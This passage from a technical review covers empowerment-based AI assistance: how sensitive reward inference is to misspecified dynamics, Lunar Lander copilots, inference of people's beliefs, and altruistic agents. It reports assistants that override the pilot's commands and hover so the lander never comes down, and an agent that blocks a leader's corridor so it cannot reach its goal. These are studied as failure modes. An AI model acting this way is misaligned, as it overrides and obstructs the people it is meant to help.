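Increasing empowerment doesn't require inferring the person's goals, but it still requires a dynamics model, so the comparison with goal inference depends on how badly the same error in that model would damage each method. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how a *slightly* wrong model affects goal inference.

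Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person's behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the assistant happened to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions, they show that

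expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · D, with D ≤ 2|A| R Δ / (1 − γ)².

Here D measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, and c is larger when behaviour reveals the reward more sharply. |A| is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward and γ the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. Δ is the largest gap between the transition probabilities the person believes in and the ones the model assumes they believe in. Halving Δ halves the bound, so better models help. But with five actions, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 1% of the probability in the wrong place (Δ = 0.02), the bound allows D to be as large as 20 nats, which guarantees very little.

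Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often their steps would go astray, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in predicted behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a simulated spacecraft landing. A more accurate model of the human also gave a more accurate reward when the policy was learned from 10 real players. In all these experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is much less to learn than a full set of preferences.

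Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject two of the choices behind Hong and colleagues' optimistic result. Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between reward parameters, but two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite order. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and never exceeds 1. They prove that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from the true ones, inference with the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. Two reward functions that far apart are nearly unrelated. An earlier theorem, in *Misspecification in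 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had already ruled out a guarantee that the inferred reward would lead to the right policy.

An error this small can matter. Suppose a button opens the correct door nine times in ten, and someone gains 100 when the correct door opens and loses 900 when the wrong one does. On average a press is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so the person is indifferent to pressing it. Under a model in which the probability is 0.89, a press is worth −10. If both stakes are a thousand times larger, its value under the model is −10,000, although the person is still indifferent.

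The theorem allows for people with such extreme, offsetting rewards, but no one in the block world has them, because every goal is a single cell. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the restricted set. The missing-goal trials went wrong because they did not meet this condition. The designer of a goal-inference assistant must therefore choose between a wide set of goals, which makes small errors in the assumed dynamics more dangerous, and a narrow set, which may leave out what the person wants.

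Empowerment does better on this point, because the bound from Alhejji and Smith's theorem holds whatever the person wants and however they behave. So the mathematics supports Du and colleagues when the error is small, but a false belief about pushing is a large one.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies that larger kind of error in goal inference. In its opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging. In the experiments, a simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them across a gridworld with lava, and the robot interpreted it assuming a different set of paths was available. Freedman and colleagues then measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot given the person's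 real options.

When the robot assumed extra paths existed but the best path was real, average regret was −0.04, so the mistake did no harm. When the best path didn't exist, average regret was 0.228, and it rose to 2.059 when the robot also left out some of the person's real paths. In the worst cases, the robot mistook the person's least bad option for the worst one available and concluded that they wanted to walk through lava. These averages are rough, since each comes from 24 cases and one case accounted for about half of the 2.059. The median regret was always 0.

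Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people have many options. This would be dangerous advice for an empowerment assistant. In the block world, wrongly assuming that the person had just one extra ability, pushing, was enough to make the assistant leave them in the trap.

More data helps with only some of these problems. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a system that learns rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. The system can't observe the full state, so it estimates the state with a learned dynamics model. Part of the paper's bound on the error shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part that comes from the wrong dynamics remains however many they make.

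*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning and whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. An observer can predict this person's best action well by assuming it is the one they took last. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much they value each alternative. An assistant could clear a path to such a person's favourite cell, but it might not know which cell to choose if that one were out of reach.

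Watching someone under different dynamics is more informative. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards can be identified, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments whose dynamics differ enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its guarantees to a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, as long as a nearby reward explains their behaviour in every environment. Each time the assistant moves a block, it creates a new environment, because the move changes where the person's steps can lead. The assistant can learn from the person's response only if it is right about what the move allows them to do.

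## The Lunar Lander copilot: random flight as a model of the pilot

In their second experiment, Du and colleagues had people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player (the pilot) shares the controls with an assistant (the copilot). The copilot has access to the lander's position, speed and tilt and the pilot's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags.

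The arrangement comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The copilot learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run reward from each of the six thruster settings. If the estimate for the pilot's command is within a fixed margin of the highest estimate, the copilot carries out the command. Otherwise, it substitutes a setting with a higher estimate.

Du and colleagues add a bonus to the copilot's reward:

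reward = game reward + c × variance of the final positions.

To get the variance, the copilot simulates 10 flights from the lander's current state, firing the thrusters at random, and measures how widely the end points scatter. Counting distinct end states was possible in the block experiment, but a count is meaningless in continuous space because nearly every flight ends somewhere different. The simulated flights presumably follow the game's own physics, so the copilot's model of the lander should be accurate, but it models the pilot much more crudely, as someone who fires the thrusters at random.

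*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that ordinary empowerment uses maximization only to score a state, not to predict what the person will do. The variance bonus has no maximization, so its random flights model the pilot as someone who presses buttons without looking at the screen.

A pilot who flies at random doesn't get far. If each step moves the lander one metre left or right, a competent pilot can be 100 metres away after 100 steps, but about 96% of random flights end within 20 metres of the start. A random pilot also doesn't react to what happens, which is most of what landing a spacecraft involves. *Goal Revelation* uses a "closed-loop" version of empowerment that lets the person react at every step. This version is never lower than the one in which the person must choose all their actions in advance.

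### Where variance and control come apart

Variance also includes scatter that nobody controls. Suppose the pilot can use side thrusters to move the lander one metre left or right. In calm air, random flights end at −1 or +1, so the variance is 1 and the pilot's empowerment is 1 bit. Now add a gust that is equally likely to push the lander another metre left or right, whatever the pilot does. The lander ends at −2, 0 or +2, and the variance doubles to 2. But half the time it ends at 0, which either choice could have produced, so empowerment halves to 0.5 bits.

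A copilot with this bonus would therefore prefer gusty air to calm air, whereas Salge and colleagues expect an agent that maximizes its real empowerment to avoid places with local noise.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes equal noise everywhere. They also assume that the noise is small compared with the effect of the actions. The total variance is the part due to the actions plus the part due to chance. If chance contributes the same amount in every state, it raises every score equally and leaves the ranking alone. When both parts are normally distributed, the mutual information is

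I = ½ log₂(V / N),

where V is the total variance and N the variance due to chance. Ranking states by V gives the same order as ranking them by I only if N doesn't vary in a way that changes the order.

The lander experiment hardly tests this assumption. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used the same game in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* and described its physics as deterministic, which would make the noise zero everywhere.

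Even without noise, the two measures can rank situations differently, because variance depends on how far apart the end points are and empowerment depends on how many there are. Four end points spaced one metre apart give 2 bits of empowerment and a variance of 1.25, while two end points six metres apart give 1 bit and a variance of 9. On a simulated pendulum, Du and colleagues found that the variance, like the known empowerment, was highest in the upright position. In the block experiment, however, using variance as a substitute for empowerment occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

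Ten flights also give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the end points are normally distributed, the standard error is about 47% of the true variance. This error probably matters less than the gust problem, because random errors average out over the many thousands of steps in the copilot's training, while a preference for gusts would remain.

### Four bad pilots

Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilot with four simulated pilots, each a damaged version of a pilot trained to land well. The undamaged pilot knew where the flags were and landed successfully 58.2% of the time without the copilot.

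| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive: never fires a thruster | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy: takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sideways-only: steers towards the flags but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The researchers trained copilots with each pilot, tried every copilot with every pilot, and reported the best result for each pilot, averaged over 10 training runs. The noisy pilot gained most from the bonus, and the laggy pilot gained nothing. Without the bonus, the noisy pilot did slightly worse with even the best copilot than it did flying alone.

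The comparison somewhat favours the bonus, because the researchers chose its coefficient c after trying values from 0.00001 to 10, and the other copilot had no such setting to tune. This tuning probably doesn't explain the gap of 22 percentage points for the noisy pilot, but it makes the smaller gaps harder to interpret.

The method is meant to increase the pilot's control, but the inactive pilot improved from 5.9% to 9.7% even though it never acts and so can't use any control it gains. Its commands also contain no information about where the flags are, so the improvement must come from the copilot's own flying, with the lander sometimes coming down between the flags by luck. Steadier flying by the copilot may also explain part of the other gains.

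None of the four pilots flies at random, so the bonus helped three of them even though its model of all four was wrong. This is probably because a tumbling or fast-falling lander soon hits the ground whatever the pilot presses, so its simulated flights end close together, while the thrusters have time to change where a slow, upright lander ends up. If so, many different models of the pilot would have ranked these states in roughly the same order, and a bad model does little harm in this game. The experiment doesn't include a task where the choice of model changes which states rank highest.

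### Twenty people at the controls

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without. Nobody told them how the copilots differed, and the order varied between participants. Both copilots had first trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot, and they kept learning while the person played.

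People landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, with standard deviations of 9 and 7 points (p < 0.0001). The study compared two copilots, so it doesn't show how well people would have done alone.

The survey gives weaker support. Participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven tests have a fair chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, so the researchers also applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

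| Statement | Without bonus | With bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |

Only the first difference remains significant after the correction. Ratings of the other three statements, on whether the copilot gave too little help, gave too much or improved over time, did not differ significantly even before it. When asked directly, participants on average leaned towards the copilot with the bonus (4.9 out of 7), and the most common answer was the strongest preference for it.

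There is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but not that it gave them a greater sense of control, which is closer to what the method is meant to increase. The 1.1-point difference may well be real, and 20 participants could easily be too few to detect it. But participants also said that the copilot steadied the lander but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

The bonus can't reflect that loss. As Du and colleagues describe them, the simulated flights apply random actions to the lander itself, as though every command took effect. If the copilot overrode everything the pilot did, the pilot's empowerment would be zero, but the bonus would be the same as before. The dynamics model is therefore wrong even if its physics is perfect, because the effect of a pilot's command depends on whether the copilot lets it through.

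### Why the copilot hovers

The coefficient c controls how much the bonus matters, and Du and colleagues set it to 0.001. They report that raising c made the copilot focus more on keeping the lander stable, and that when c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, sometimes preventing a landing.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a landing earns 100 points once, and the copilot values each step's reward at 0.99 times the previous step's. If the variance is 50 while the lander hovers, the bonus is 50c per step, and hovering indefinitely is worth about 50c/(1 − 0.99) = 5,000c. With c = 0.001 that is 5 points, so landing earns much more. With c = 0.1 it is 500 points, so the copilot maximizes its reward by never landing. The penalty for running out of time won't change this, because a penalty 1,000 steps away is discounted to less than a ten-thousandth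 of its size.

A larger coefficient also makes the copilot override more of the pilot's commands. It lowers the estimated value of descending relative to staying up, so more commands fall short by more than the margin.

The copilot hovers because its objective rewards keeping options open, while the pilot wants to land. Better information about the lander would not fix this, because a landed spacecraft can reach fewer positions than one in the air. Even a copilot that computed empowerment exactly would have a reason to stay up.

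The overriding is partly a fault of the model. If the simulated flights included the copilot's own interventions, overriding the pilot would lower the score, so the copilot would have a reason to let the pilot steer, but still little reason to let the pilot land. The two faults look alike because in both cases the pilot presses a button and the lander doesn't come down. A researcher can tell them apart by correcting the model and checking whether the behaviour stops.

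Whether hovering does harm also depends on the task. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) includes a variant called Lunar Reacher, in which the target is a random point above the ground. The lander has to stay in the air to succeed, so a copilot that tends to hover would do no harm as long as it let the pilot choose where.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) addresses excessive help more directly. Its copilot estimates the value of its own action and the pilot's without assuming a particular goal, and compares them to decide which to carry out. In the landing game this should favour coming down, since every possible goal is on the ground. This method requires some knowledge of what the goals have in common, which a bonus for variance doesn't contain.

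### The pilot who is wrong about the controls

The pilots so far have known what the thrusters do, even if they used them badly, but beginners at Lunar Lander often don't. According to Reddy and colleagues, beginners play as though they underestimate gravity, and they crash a lot. Commands that look careless might be sensible given the physics the player has in mind.

Reddy and colleagues use this idea to infer people's mistaken beliefs. They assume that a person is more likely to choose actions that seem better to them:

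π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value the person expects from action a in state s. That value satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

The expectation is over the next states s′ that the *person* thinks the action might lead to. Goal inference usually puts the real dynamics into this equation and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with known rewards and look for the dynamics that make the observed actions most likely.

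Watching someone do a single task isn't enough to tell what they believe their actions do. If they always walk towards the same target, their behaviour fits the belief that every action leads straight there. Watching them pursue several targets rules this out.

Once the copilot has an estimate of the person's beliefs, it can correct their commands. It works out where the person expects a command to take the lander, and then picks the action that really comes closest to doing that. In symbols, it chooses the action a that minimizes

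D( T_believed(s′ | s, a_person) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The copilot doesn't need to know the person's goal at this stage, only where they are trying to go next.

The first test used simulated people, because their beliefs were known. Some mixed up the direction buttons on a 7-by-7 grid, and the method recovered their beliefs more accurately when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied from cell to cell. Another ignored inertia, treating thrust as if it set the speed directly. The method recovered that belief correctly and helped the person go straight to the target instead of swinging back and forth around it.

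Twelve people then played 45 games of Lunar Lander with this help and 45 without it, in varying order. By the method's estimate, they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, they succeeded significantly more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and the players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which made it easier to keep the lander steady.

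With the copilot's help, agreement with the survey item "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7 (p < 0.01, without a correction for the survey's ten items). Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't significant. Even without help, people mostly felt that the lander responded to their buttons, but not that it did what they meant.

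This doesn't prove that the inferred beliefs were right. A slower lander is easier for anyone with ordinary reactions, including someone who understands the physics perfectly. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real ones are too demanding to plan with. The copilot's correction may work equally well in either case, but explaining the physics would help only if the player had a false belief about it.

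### Options the person cannot find

An assistant can know exactly what every action does and still overestimate what a person can do. In the earlier building example, the person can reach two rooms and the assistant can open a side door to two more. This time, a level corridor replaces the stairs and leads to six other rooms. Boxes block the corridor, and behind them is a door with a four-digit keypad.

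The person can press the keys, and the right code opens the door, so an accurate dynamics model includes all six rooms. Clearing the boxes scores 3 bits and opening the side door scores 2, so the assistant clears the boxes. But nobody has told the person the code, and finding it would take about 5,000 attempts on average, so in practice they still have two rooms. The loss is the same as with the stairs, even though every entry in the model is correct this time.

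Telling the person the code is the obvious solution and the most useful thing the assistant could do. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment has no reason to do it, because the code opens the door whether or not the person knows it, so telling them doesn't change their calculated empowerment.

Computing empowerment from the person's beliefs instead of the real dynamics doesn't solve this. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the belief-based version subjective empowerment and the version based on the real dynamics objective empowerment. For the keypad door alone, objective empowerment is 1 bit, since the door can end up open or shut. Someone who considers every code equally likely has a subjective empowerment of almost 0. Someone who is wrongly certain that the code is 1234 has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit, the same as the objective value, but still can't open the door. *Active Inference*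 uses a third term, "true empowerment", for what the agent can actually do, but doesn't give a working definition.

Swapping two buttons leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a pilot who has left and right reversed still scores 1 bit, despite going the wrong way every time. A definition that detects this mistake would probably have to include what the person is trying to do with each action. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead measures power with an explicit model of human behaviour, which can include what people know.

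### Finding out what people believe

Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, built an assistant that gives people the information they are missing. The researchers withheld two facts about a cooking game from each of twenty players. Some players, for example, weren't told that the "A" key opened locked doors. The assistant compared the players' moves with an expert's, inferred which rules they had wrong, and displayed tips that the researchers had written in advance. The players then played again.

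The assistant identified and corrected 89.5% of the gaps, but only 55.5% of its corrections concerned something the player didn't know. Players reported an average of 1.9 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones. The overlap between their steps and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844. Everyone received tips before the second attempt, so practice may account for some of the increase.

Unnecessary tips do fairly little harm, and players still rated the tips' helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5. An assistant can also wait until a false belief causes trouble. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent while someone is wrong about where an apple is, and steps in only when they fail to find it. That belief is about where things are, though, not what actions do. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) also infers beliefs about where things are, by monitoring a person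 around the house, and assumes that the person's perception is perfect.

People's beliefs about what their actions do change with experience, but Reddy and colleagues treat them as fixed. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict how each experience would change a person's beliefs, using data from 12 people learning to operate a robot arm. The robot then used these predictions to teach 10 other people to control an arm that consistently drifted in one direction.

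At first the robot exaggerated the drift, which made the drift easier to learn. People's commands became significantly closer to the best ones than when they learned alone (p = 0.001), although they didn't feel that they performed better or understood the arm better. The robot's input made up half of every movement, so early on the arm followed people's commands less closely. An assistant that tried to maximize people's control at each moment would avoid teaching this way. To teach like this, an assistant would have to value what people could do later and know that their ability depends on what they have learned.

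All three methods for inferring beliefs about actions have to be trained on tasks where the person's goal is known. The lander had to reach a known site, the cooks had a recipe and the arm had four marked targets. This requirement makes the methods awkward to use in an assistant that is meant to work without knowing the goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the real dynamics can be recovered, up to a limited error, from an agent's goals and sufficiently competent behaviour. But even when the goals are known, recovering the agent's own *beliefs* about the dynamics takes further assumptions about its consistency.

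Researchers can sometimes learn a person's goals without knowing their beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people had the same goal but different beliefs about how a robot could achieve it, so they made different choices when comparing short stretches of its behaviour. The paper's method recovered the same reward function from both by assuming that people judge each stretch partly by how good a position they think it leaves the robot in.

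As a practical compromise, an empowerment assistant could learn people's beliefs during a practice period with set tasks and leave their goals open afterwards. Reddy and colleagues did this with their copilot, which needed to know the landing sites only while it was learning. An empowerment assistant could then exclude from its calculation any option the person wouldn't know how to reach, and count teaching the person to reach it as a gain in empowerment. Reddy and colleagues used the inferred beliefs to correct commands and, in simulation, to infer rewards. They didn't estimate empowerment, so their study doesn't show whether an estimate based on inferred beliefs would lead to better help.

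## The altruistic agent that learns by watching

Du and colleagues' copilot needed a simulator, and Reddy and colleagues' copilot needed practice tasks with known goals. An assistant that only had to watch where the person goes might need neither. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques designed such an assistant in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). They call it the altruistic agent (the altruist, for short) and call the agent it helps the leader. In their experiments, the leader is a simulated agent that first learns to pursue its own goal and then keeps a fixed policy. The altruist's reward is an estimate of how much choice the leader has. The altruist doesn't know the leader's goal and gets no reward when the leader reaches it.

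The hope is that a leader with more choice will do better whatever its goal is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives this some theoretical support. It proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. But there are exceptions, such as a leader whose goal lies at the end of a dead-end corridor.

### Three measures of choice

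All three measures depend on π, the leader's policy. Two of them use the probability p(s′) that the leader will be in state s′ after n steps, where n is the horizon:

discrete choice = the number of states s′ with p(s′) > 0

entropic choice = H(S) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

immediate choice = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s).

Discrete choice ignores how likely each state is. Entropic choice takes this into account and never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice. If a leader can end up in any of eight rooms, but goes to one of them 65% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time, discrete choice is 8, which corresponds to 3 bits, while entropic choice is 1.92 bits.

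Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads to a different state. That condition roughly holds on open ground but not beside a wall. Suppose a leader has blocks on all four sides, like the person in Du and colleagues' experiment, and keeps trying all five moves at random. Its immediate choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, although it can't go anywhere.

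The measures depend on what the leader tends to do, so they can also make a free agent look trapped. If a leader always takes the single best action in a predictable world, its entropic choice is 0 everywhere, the same as a prisoner's. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the leader usually chooses better actions but sometimes takes others, much as Reddy and colleagues assume about pilots.

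The state of the environment includes the altruist's own position, so an altruist that maximized the entropy of the whole state could raise its score by wandering at random. The researchers therefore condition the entropy on the altruist's actions, which leaves only the uncertainty that those actions don't explain.

### The term they leave out

If A stands for the leader's next n actions, its effective empowerment is

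I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

The first term on the right is entropic choice, and the last is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

Franzmeyer and colleagues drop the last term because, to calculate it, the altruist would have to identify the leader's actions and have a simulator that shows where each sequence of actions leads. Entropic choice requires only a record of states. It is much easier to see that someone has gone into the kitchen than to work out every action that took them there.

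When the leader's actions don't fully determine where it ends up, chance adds to its entropic choice, as it did with the useless panel of buttons. In a simulation from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent can open or close a fence that confines its pet, which moves at random. When the agent's objective gave as much weight to the entropy of locations as to the entropy of its own actions, it left the fence open nearly all the time. This seems kind to a pet, but the agent would have the same reason to leave the fence open for a ball blown around the field by the wind.

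Other agents can produce the same error. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) notes that the choice measures assume only the leader's own actions affect which states it can reach. If a crowd pushes the leader into one of several rooms at random, entropic choice rises even though the leader has less control. Conditioning on the altruist's actions means the altruist gains nothing by pushing the leader around at random, but it could still gain by guiding the leader into the crowd.

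### A table of observed moves

To forecast where the leader will go, the altruist keeps a table T(x) for each position x in which it might stand. Each entry is a frequency:

T(x)ᵢⱼ = (moves from state i to state j) / (all observations of state i),

counting only observations made while the altruist stayed at x. Multiplying the table by itself extends the forecast. If s is a row of zeros with a single 1 for the current state, then s T(x)ⁿ gives the probability of every state n steps later. Discrete choice is the number of non-zero entries in that row, and entropic choice is the row's entropy.

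Separate tables need a lot of data. In a room with 25 cells, the leader and the altruist can occupy 600 pairs of positions, and the altruist has to learn the leader's next move for each pair. With 100 cells there are 9,900 pairs. The altruist can't apply what it learns about the leader's moves while standing in one cell to the next cell, even when the two situations are almost identical. With few observations, the estimated entropy also tends to be too low, as in the earlier example of the eight rooms.

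The most serious gap is that the altruist treats moves it has never seen as impossible. Suppose cells 1 to 6 lie in a row, with a door between cells 3 and 4 that is open only while the altruist stands on a switch elsewhere. The leader is in cell 2. Within four steps it can reach three cells if the door is shut and all six if it is open. But if the leader has never gone through the door, the entry for moving from cell 3 to cell 4 is zero in every table. There is no other route, so the forecast for cells 4, 5 and 6 is zero however many times the altruist multiplies the table. Standing on the switch therefore scores no better than standing anywhere else.

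This error can persist because the altruist has no reason to open the door, so the door stays shut and the table is never corrected. Opening the door occasionally may not be enough, because the leader also has to go through it. If a leader beside the open door goes through one time in twenty, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in 20 opportunities, and it takes about 60 opportunities to bring that chance below 5%. A leader that has learned that the door is always shut may never try.

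The conditions in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiment helped both agents learn about the door. The leader learned its policy while the altruist moved at random, so the leader had a chance to discover that the door sometimes opened. The altruist then learned by trial and error in a small grid, where it would sometimes step on the switch by accident. A household robot told not to touch the doors would not collect this evidence.

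As with the new panel of buttons, the score also depends on the table's default for what the altruist has never observed. If the default is that the leader stays where it is, every unexplored place looks like a trap. If the leader is instead assumed equally likely to go to any of the six cells, an unexplored place scores 2.58 bits, the highest possible value.

Rare false entries distort discrete choice much more than entropic choice. Suppose a faulty sensor once records the leader passing through the closed door, and the forecast then gives the three cells beyond it a combined probability of 0.001. Discrete choice rises from 3 to 6, as if the door were open. If the leader is equally likely to be in any of the three cells on each side, entropic choice rises by only about 0.01 bits. Entropic choice gives little weight to unlikely outcomes, so it also gives little weight to an exit that the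 leader rarely uses but might badly need.

Small errors in the table's entries can grow as the forecast gets longer. If up to 5% of the probability in each row is misplaced, as much as 46% can be misplaced after 12 steps.

Multiplying the table also assumes that the leader's next move depends only on the current state, not on where the leader came from or what it is trying to do. Suppose someone always goes from the bedroom through the hall to the kitchen, and from the front door through the hall to the office. If they make both trips equally often, the table gives them an even chance of going from the hall to the kitchen or the office. From the bedroom, the two-step forecast therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, although they are certain to go to the kitchen. The forecast is wrong, but it is arguably a better measure of their options than the correct prediction, because they could have gone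 to the office.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the altruist will stand still for all n steps. This is reasonable while the altruist holds a door open, but less so when the leader has to pass two doors in succession and the altruist must walk from one switch to the other. Until the leader passes the first door, no forecast includes the rooms beyond the second. The altruist can still learn to help in such a case because it maximizes the leader's choice over time, not just the current estimate. If the rooms beyond the second door raise its reward later, some of that value carries back to the earlier steps. The amount depends on the discount factor, which is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one's.

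### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method with the learned table in two versions of a small grid. In the first, a door separates the leader from an apple, and only the altruist can open it, by standing on a switch. The door closes when the altruist steps off. In the second, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a corridor. The leader needs no help, but the altruist can block the leader by standing in the entrance.

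The experiments used horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With the longest horizon and the higher discount factor, the altruist opened the door in the first test and kept out of the way in the second. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, it failed to open the door. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour.

Suppose the altruist is five steps from the switch and opening the door would add an amount g to its reward at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.7, going to the switch is worth 0.7⁵/(1 − 0.7) × g, or about 0.56g. With a discount factor of 0.1, it is worth about 0.00001g, so almost any immediate gain is worth more.

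The dead end produced a more troubling result. When the horizon was short and the discount factor was high, the altruist blocked the entrance to the corridor, which kept the leader from the apple inside. At the end of a corridor, a leader looking one step ahead can reach only two states, by waiting or stepping back, compared with five in the open. An altruist that plans for the future but measures choice one step at a time will therefore try to keep the leader out of the corridor.

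A perfect table would not prevent this, just as better information about the lander would not have stopped the copilot from hovering. A longer horizon solved the problem in this grid because a leader at the end of the corridor could get out within the forecast, but it might not in a larger building. For example, with a horizon of 12, a leader at the end of a 20-cell corridor can reach 13 cells, while a leader in the middle of a large open hall can reach 313.

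The researchers also ran Assistance via Empowerment, Du and colleagues' method, in both tests. The assistant opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 steps, and it avoided blocking the corridor only with horizons of 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only with a horizon of 2. A designer who had tuned the method on the door alone could easily have chosen 4, and the assistant would then have kept the leader from the apple.

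This comparison is evidence that both methods are sensitive to the horizon. It is not evidence that one handles a wrong dynamics model better, because the researchers didn't introduce errors into either model. They could also tell which settings were good only by checking whether the leader got its apple, which is a difficulty for any assistant meant to work without knowing the goal.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* criticizes empowerment partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. The paper instead measures power by how well an agent could do on average across possible goals, with later rewards discounted. This measure doesn't need a fixed horizon, but it does need a set of goals to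 average over.

### Foraging and tag

The remaining tests use larger environments, where forecasting the leader's state far ahead takes a lot of computation, so Franzmeyer and colleagues switched to immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents must stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it, so the leader depends on the altruist's cooperation. In a game of tag, pursuers chase the leader through a continuous space, and altruistic agents can protect it by blocking the pursuers.

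Across the experiments, altruists performed comparably to agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. This is a strong result because the altruists' objective includes nothing about apples or pursuers. It shows that giving the leader more choice can lead to useful help in games much more complicated than the grid with the door.

But it doesn't show that an altruist could learn to do this by watching. In both games, the researchers calculated the reward directly from the leader's policy, to keep estimation errors out of the results. In effect, the altruist had access to the exact probability of each action the leader might take. An assistant helping a real person would have to estimate these probabilities from the person's behaviour, and the experiments don't show how much performance would fall as the estimates got worse.

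Even with direct access, one problem remained in tag, where a neural network represents the leader's policy. A network's output can be unreliable in positions that it rarely met during training, and an altruist rewarded for high entropy has an incentive to seek out positions where the entropy is high only because the output is unreliable. The researchers therefore used the median entropy from five networks. If the five entropies are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.3 bits, the mean is 1.14 but the median is 0.9, so the one extreme value has little effect. The median doesn't help when three or more networks make the same mistake, which can happen if they all lack experience of the same positions.

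The success in tag is probably also due partly to the game, in which low entropy in the leader's actions is a reasonable sign of danger. A leader with a pursuer close behind has one good way to run. If it takes that direction 90% of the time and each of four other actions 2.5% of the time, its immediate choice is 0.67 bits. Once it is safe, it may move in any direction, and its immediate choice can rise to 2.32 bits.

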